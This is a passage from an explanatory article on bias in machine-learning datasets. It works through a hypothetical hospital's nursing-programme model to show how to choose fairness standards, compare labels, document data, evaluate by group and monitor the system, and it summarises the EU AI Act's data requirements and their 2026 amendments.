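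This argument depends on the data being wrong. If the college's record is accurate and B's trainees really are less likely to be competent because they had less time to practise, a model required to accept equal shares of both groups will make more mistakes about who is competent now. The college may have good reason to accept these extra mistakes, but testing the model on better data won't remove them.

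## What can practitioners do instead of seeking neutral data?

Developers can't obtain data that satisfy every standard, but they can choose a standard, test whether their data meet it and decide what to do if the data fall short. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State the decision, the people it affects and the construct.
2. Choose the standard the data must meet, and record who chose it.
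3. Compare candidate labels.
4. Document where the data came from.
5. Test the model on each group.
6. Correct, restrict or abandon the system.
7. Watch it in use and reopen the earlier choices.

In a field guide to machine learning datasets, Ciston (2025) says there is no correct procedure and no ideal dataset. The order above isn't strict either, since teams often reconsider their choice of label after a bad result when testing groups. As an example, a hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients and 300 places in a programme of extra nursing care, much like the one in the American study.

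### Stating the decision and the standard

"Find high-risk patients" is too vague a goal to test data against, because a patient may be at high risk of dying, of costing a lot or of missing appointments. This hospital has to decide who gets a place next year. Its decision affects the 300 patients who will get one, the 9,700 who will not, and sick people nearby who are missing from its data because they never registered. The construct is need, which the hospital defines as the chance that a patient's health will get much worse in a way that nurses could prevent.

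The hospital might want patients with equal need to have an equal chance of a place, whatever their ethnic group. Or it might favour patients from districts that have long had poor healthcare, even over others who are just as ill. These standards call for different data, since only the second requires knowing where people have lived. The hospital's board should choose between them, because the board, not the developers, answers for the programme. Suppose it chooses equal chances for equal need. The team writes down the standard, the reasons for it and the names of the people who chose it, so that others know whom to challenge.

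Ciston points out that taking no position on a dataset's ethical questions is still taking a position. If the team had skipped this discussion and trained its model on costs, it would have given places to the patients the hospital spends the most on.

### Comparing candidate labels

According to Högberg and colleagues, the field has no standard way to compare the effects of different labelling choices, so a team has to devise its own. It can save effort by looking only at the cases where the choice matters.

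Suppose the hospital's candidate labels are next year's costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The team trains a model on each label and compares the two models' top 300 patients. If 180 patients are on both lists and 9,580 are on neither, the choice of label affects only the other 240. The cost model selects 120 of them, and the illness model selects the other 120.

Doctors can examine 60 randomly chosen patients from each set of 120, without knowing which model selected them. If 24 of the cost model's patients and 39 of the illness model's patients need the programme, the illness label is better, because chance is unlikely to produce so large a gap. The doctors should run new tests instead of relying on old records, because the UK Biobank study showed that a model trained on diagnoses can look good when judged against diagnoses and still miss many sick people.

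This comparison can't reveal patients whom both models miss. To estimate how many there are, doctors could examine a random 200 of the 9,580 patients on neither list. If four of the 200 need the programme, the models have probably missed about 190 people, although the true number could plausibly be between 50 and 480.

### Datasheets

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, as electronic components do. Its creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering these questions would make people think about their choices, so they did not want software to fill in the answers.

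Undocumented choices can mislead later users. Högberg and colleagues describe public collections of MRI scans whose makers had processed the images without recording how. The processing made the task artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans. They also note that Adult, which supplied the income data in the label-flipping experiments described earlier, began as a demonstration for a data visualisation tool, but researchers have since used it for very different purposes.

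A datasheet can also expose gaps in a dataset's categories. In the Spanish hearing-loss study, Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. Once the list included one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Such an omission is much easier to spot in a list of categories than in a finished table where every participant has some occupation.

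Many datasets lack full documentation. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards, which are similar to datasheets, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Every recommended section was present in 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular datasets' cards, the section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover biases and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text.

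The hospital's datasheet should record that the data cover only registered patients, that a condition appears only if a doctor diagnosed it, and that the team tested the labels for this programme but not for other uses, such as setting insurance premiums. As *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes, most documentation schemes are qualitative, so the team might add a few measurements, such as a Data Bias Profile.

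### Testing each group

*Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting a model's performance separately for each group, as *Gender Shades* did for face analysis. It requires enough cases from every group. To estimate the share of worsening patients the model detects to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital needs roughly 80 such patients from each group. If a fifth of patients get worse, the hospital has to test the model on about 400 patients per group.

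The results can still mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently on groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose the hospital's model also produces a longer list of patients for doctors to review, and puts everyone with a high-risk record on it. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients from each of two groups.

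| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with high-risk records | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, get worse | 100 | 200 |
| Patients with low-risk records | 800 | 600 |
| Of these, get worse | 80 | 60 |
| Model's accuracy | 82% | 74% |
| Share of worsening patients on the list | 56% | 77% |

Patients with the same kind of record have the same chance of getting worse in both groups, and the model treats them alike. But more of B's patients have high-risk records, so the model seems to serve B worse when judged by accuracy, and A worse when judged by the share of worsening patients it finds. High-risk patients lower the accuracy because only half of them get worse, so the model is wrong about half of them.

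Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the raw comparison with a weighted one. The team gives B the same mix of records as A by weighting each B patient:

weight = share of A with that kind of record ÷ share of B with that kind of record

Each B patient with a high-risk record then counts as 0.5 of a patient, and each one with a low-risk record counts as 1.33. The model is right about 200 of the high-risk patients in B and 540 of the low-risk ones, so its weighted accuracy for B is (0.5 × 200 + 1.33 × 540) ÷ 1,000, or 82%, the same as for A.

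Now suppose 120 of B's patients with low-risk records get worse instead of 60, because doctors overlooked some of their illnesses. B's weighted accuracy falls to 74%. The different mix of records can no longer explain the gap, so the team should look for a fault in the records or the model.

The choice of what to adjust for also matters. In the Spanish Alzheimer's study, women were on average two years younger than men among healthy participants and those with Alzheimer's, and four years younger among those with mild cognitive impairment. Age could therefore explain part of a difference between the sexes. But a gap can be unjust even when it can be explained. If B's patients have more high-risk records because they are poorer, weighting removes the effect of poverty from the comparison but doesn't make anyone healthier.

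Neither comparison is reliable if people are missing from the data for reasons connected with the outcome. Suppose that 67 of B's 120 worsening patients with low-risk records went to another hospital and dropped out of the dataset. Of the 533 patients who remain, 53 got worse, or 10%, the same rate as in A, so the weighted comparison would not detect the problem. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers have to state their assumptions about how cases entered the data, because the data alone can't confirm them. To check its assumptions, the hospital would need to ask nearby hospitals how many of its patients they had admitted.

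### Test data from people who agreed to provide it

Testing by group requires reliable information about who belongs to which group. Many image collections also took people's pictures from the web without asking them. In 2025 Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to demonstrate an alternative. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph.

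Detailed annotations can help developers explain a gap in accuracy between groups as well as detect it. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and traced this partly to greater variety in those people's hairstyles. Developers would have missed that link if the test set had recorded only gender.

Consent doesn't make a sample representative. People who volunteer to photograph themselves for money may differ from people who don't. FHIBE's 1,981 participants also average only about 24 per country, which is too few to compare most countries with one another. The dataset is mainly for evaluation, so developers still have to find training data elsewhere.

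The hospital could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. It could invite randomly chosen patients from each group to have blood tests and state their own ethnicity, and use the results only for testing. It should record how many decline, since refusal could make even this sample unrepresentative.

### Involving the people affected

Patients know things that the hospital's records omit, such as why some people miss appointments. They can also help the board choose a standard. The best time to ask them is before the team picks a label, because by the testing stage it may be too late to change much.

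Involving the people a system affects can improve it. In the 2019 project WeBuildAI, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they thought donations should be shared out, and each model's output counted as a vote on where to send a donation. The researchers reported that this improved the fairness of the process and the distribution of the food.

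In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed research on participation in AI design and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people but left the important decisions to the designers. Mona Sloane and colleagues have warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses consultation to legitimise a decision it has already made.

A small panel can also leave people out. If 8% of the hospital's patients speak little English, a panel of 12 randomly chosen patients has a 37% chance of including none of them. The hospital can reserve places for such patients and pay for interpreters. Panel members may still disagree, and somebody will have to decide between them. Patients can judge whether the programme should favour deprived districts, but their experience can't settle factual questions such as how many illnesses the records omit.

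### Correcting, restricting or abandoning the system

The team should decide what results would be unacceptable before it sees any. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds, particularly after months of work. The team should compare the model with what the hospital would do without it, such as relying on doctors' referrals, because those may be biased too.

In the example, illnesses were overlooked because of measurement bias, so the team can correct the problem by testing more of B's patients and retraining the model on the results. The repairs in the previous section also have to match the kind of bias. Until the new model is ready, the hospital could keep using the old one but let doctors add patients to the review list and never turn anyone away because of a low score.

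Restricting a model's use also makes sense when it has worked only in narrow conditions. Most participants in the Spanish hearing-loss study had cochlear implants from one manufacturer, so the findings may not hold for people with other implants. A clinic could use a model built on that data only for patients with that manufacturer's implants until there is evidence about the others.

The hospital should abandon the model, even after spending money on it, if no available label reflects need in some group or if the model finds fewer sick patients than the doctors already do. Ciston likewise advises teams to pause or stop a project when necessary.

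### Watching the system in use

A useful programme changes the data that later models learn from. Suppose 300 patients each have a 50% chance of getting worse, and the nurses' visits halve that risk. Next year's records will show that only 25% of them got worse. A model trained on those records without data on who received the visits will rank such patients below untreated patients with a 30% risk, and the hospital may stop the visits that were lowering their risk.

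The team can reduce this problem by recording who had a place. It could also fill some places by lottery among patients whose scores are close to the cutoff. Comparing the winners with the losers would show how much the programme helps, although with 40 winners a year the hospital would probably need several years of results to be confident.

The hospital should repeat its group tests every year, and also whenever it opens a clinic, changes a laboratory test or starts using the model for another purpose. The board should also reconsider the standard. A rule of equal chances for equal need might have seemed right when the programme had 300 places, but if it grows to 3,000, the board may want to seek out people who never registered.

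### What the EU's AI Act requires of data

European lawmakers moved in a similar direction, from requiring flawless data to judging data by its purpose. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". An explanatory recital tied these qualities to the system's purpose, but the sentence in the article that set the requirement did not.

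Taken literally, the draft's requirement was impossible to meet. If a hospital holds 100 entries for each of 10,000 patients and 99.9% of the entries are correct, 1,000 are wrong. The requirement also would not have addressed contextual bias, because data can describe an unequal society without containing any errors.

The final text requires data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and representative enough for it, but complete and without mistakes only "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's *Article 10* page includes this text with its 2026 amendments. The summary at the top of the page still describes the data as "free of errors", but it also states that summaries aren't legally binding.

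Article 10 does not use the terms collection, measurement and contextual bias, but its requirements cover all three.

| Kind of bias | Most relevant requirements in Article 10 |
|---|---|
| Collection | Data suited to the people the system is for and to the place and setting where they will encounter it |
| Measurement | Stated assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure; as few errors as possible |
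| Contextual | A search for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and measures against those found |

The last requirement also applies to the other kinds of bias, especially in systems whose outputs affect their future inputs, such as the nursing programme. It provides part of a standard by referring to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The US procurement rules instead require developers to make models neutral.

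Article 10 does not specify how representative data must be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details, and a developer who follows an official standard is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published practical recommendations in its *Data and data governance guideline*, but they aren't legally binding.

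### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The hospital can't compare ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law lets organisations use special categories of data only on limited grounds. The special categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. A developer who avoids special-category data may be unable to find out whether a system discriminates.

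The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop the systems or put their names on them) use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require these newly included groups to look for bias.

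An organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect patients but make some good practices harder. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from examining the records. The deletion rule suits a single correction better than annual tests, so a hospital that checks its model every year may have to justify collecting or keeping the data each time.

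### The Act's dates as of December 2026

The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August, but Article 10 does not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as access to essential public services, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The hospital's model could fall into either category, depending on its design and use. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can look for bias before the obligations start.

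Lawmakers gave late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they have only given Brussels more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and postponing the demands does not change that. People harmed by a biased system have the opposite reason to object, since they must wait longer for protection. A model on the market before the relevant date can also generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

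### Disclosure without repair

A frank datasheet leaves a dataset's faults in place, though the team that published it may feel it has dealt with them. Ciston observes that researchers and organisations keep using datasets they know cause harm, perhaps because the data are convenient or everyone else in the field uses them. A warning also leaves later users to fix the problem, and they may be less able to do so than the people who wrote the warning.

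Publicity sometimes gets biased systems fixed. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products within months, but outsiders could retest those products and customers could go elsewhere. Patients usually can't test a hospital's model or switch hospitals, and may not know that a model has ranked them.

The hospital should therefore record in its datasheet who will fix each serious fault, by when, and which uses of the data are prohibited until then. Article 10 also requires providers to go beyond disclosure. They must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, determine how to address them, and take appropriate measures against the harmful biases they find.

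### What a small team can afford

All this takes time, and Arias-Duart and colleagues report that many hospitals are now building their own small models. A hospital that does so takes on a provider's obligations under the AI Act. Under the amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may submit technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to create, but the data requirements are the same for everyone.

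The label comparison described earlier requires 320 examinations, 120 to choose between the models and 200 to look for patients both models missed. At half an hour each, they would take one doctor 160 hours, or about four weeks. A team that has time for only some of these should start with the 120, because changing the label alone removed most of the measured disparity in the American case. A team that can't spare even the 60 hours those would take has little evidence that its model finds the patients who need help, and no good reason to prefer it to doctors' referrals.
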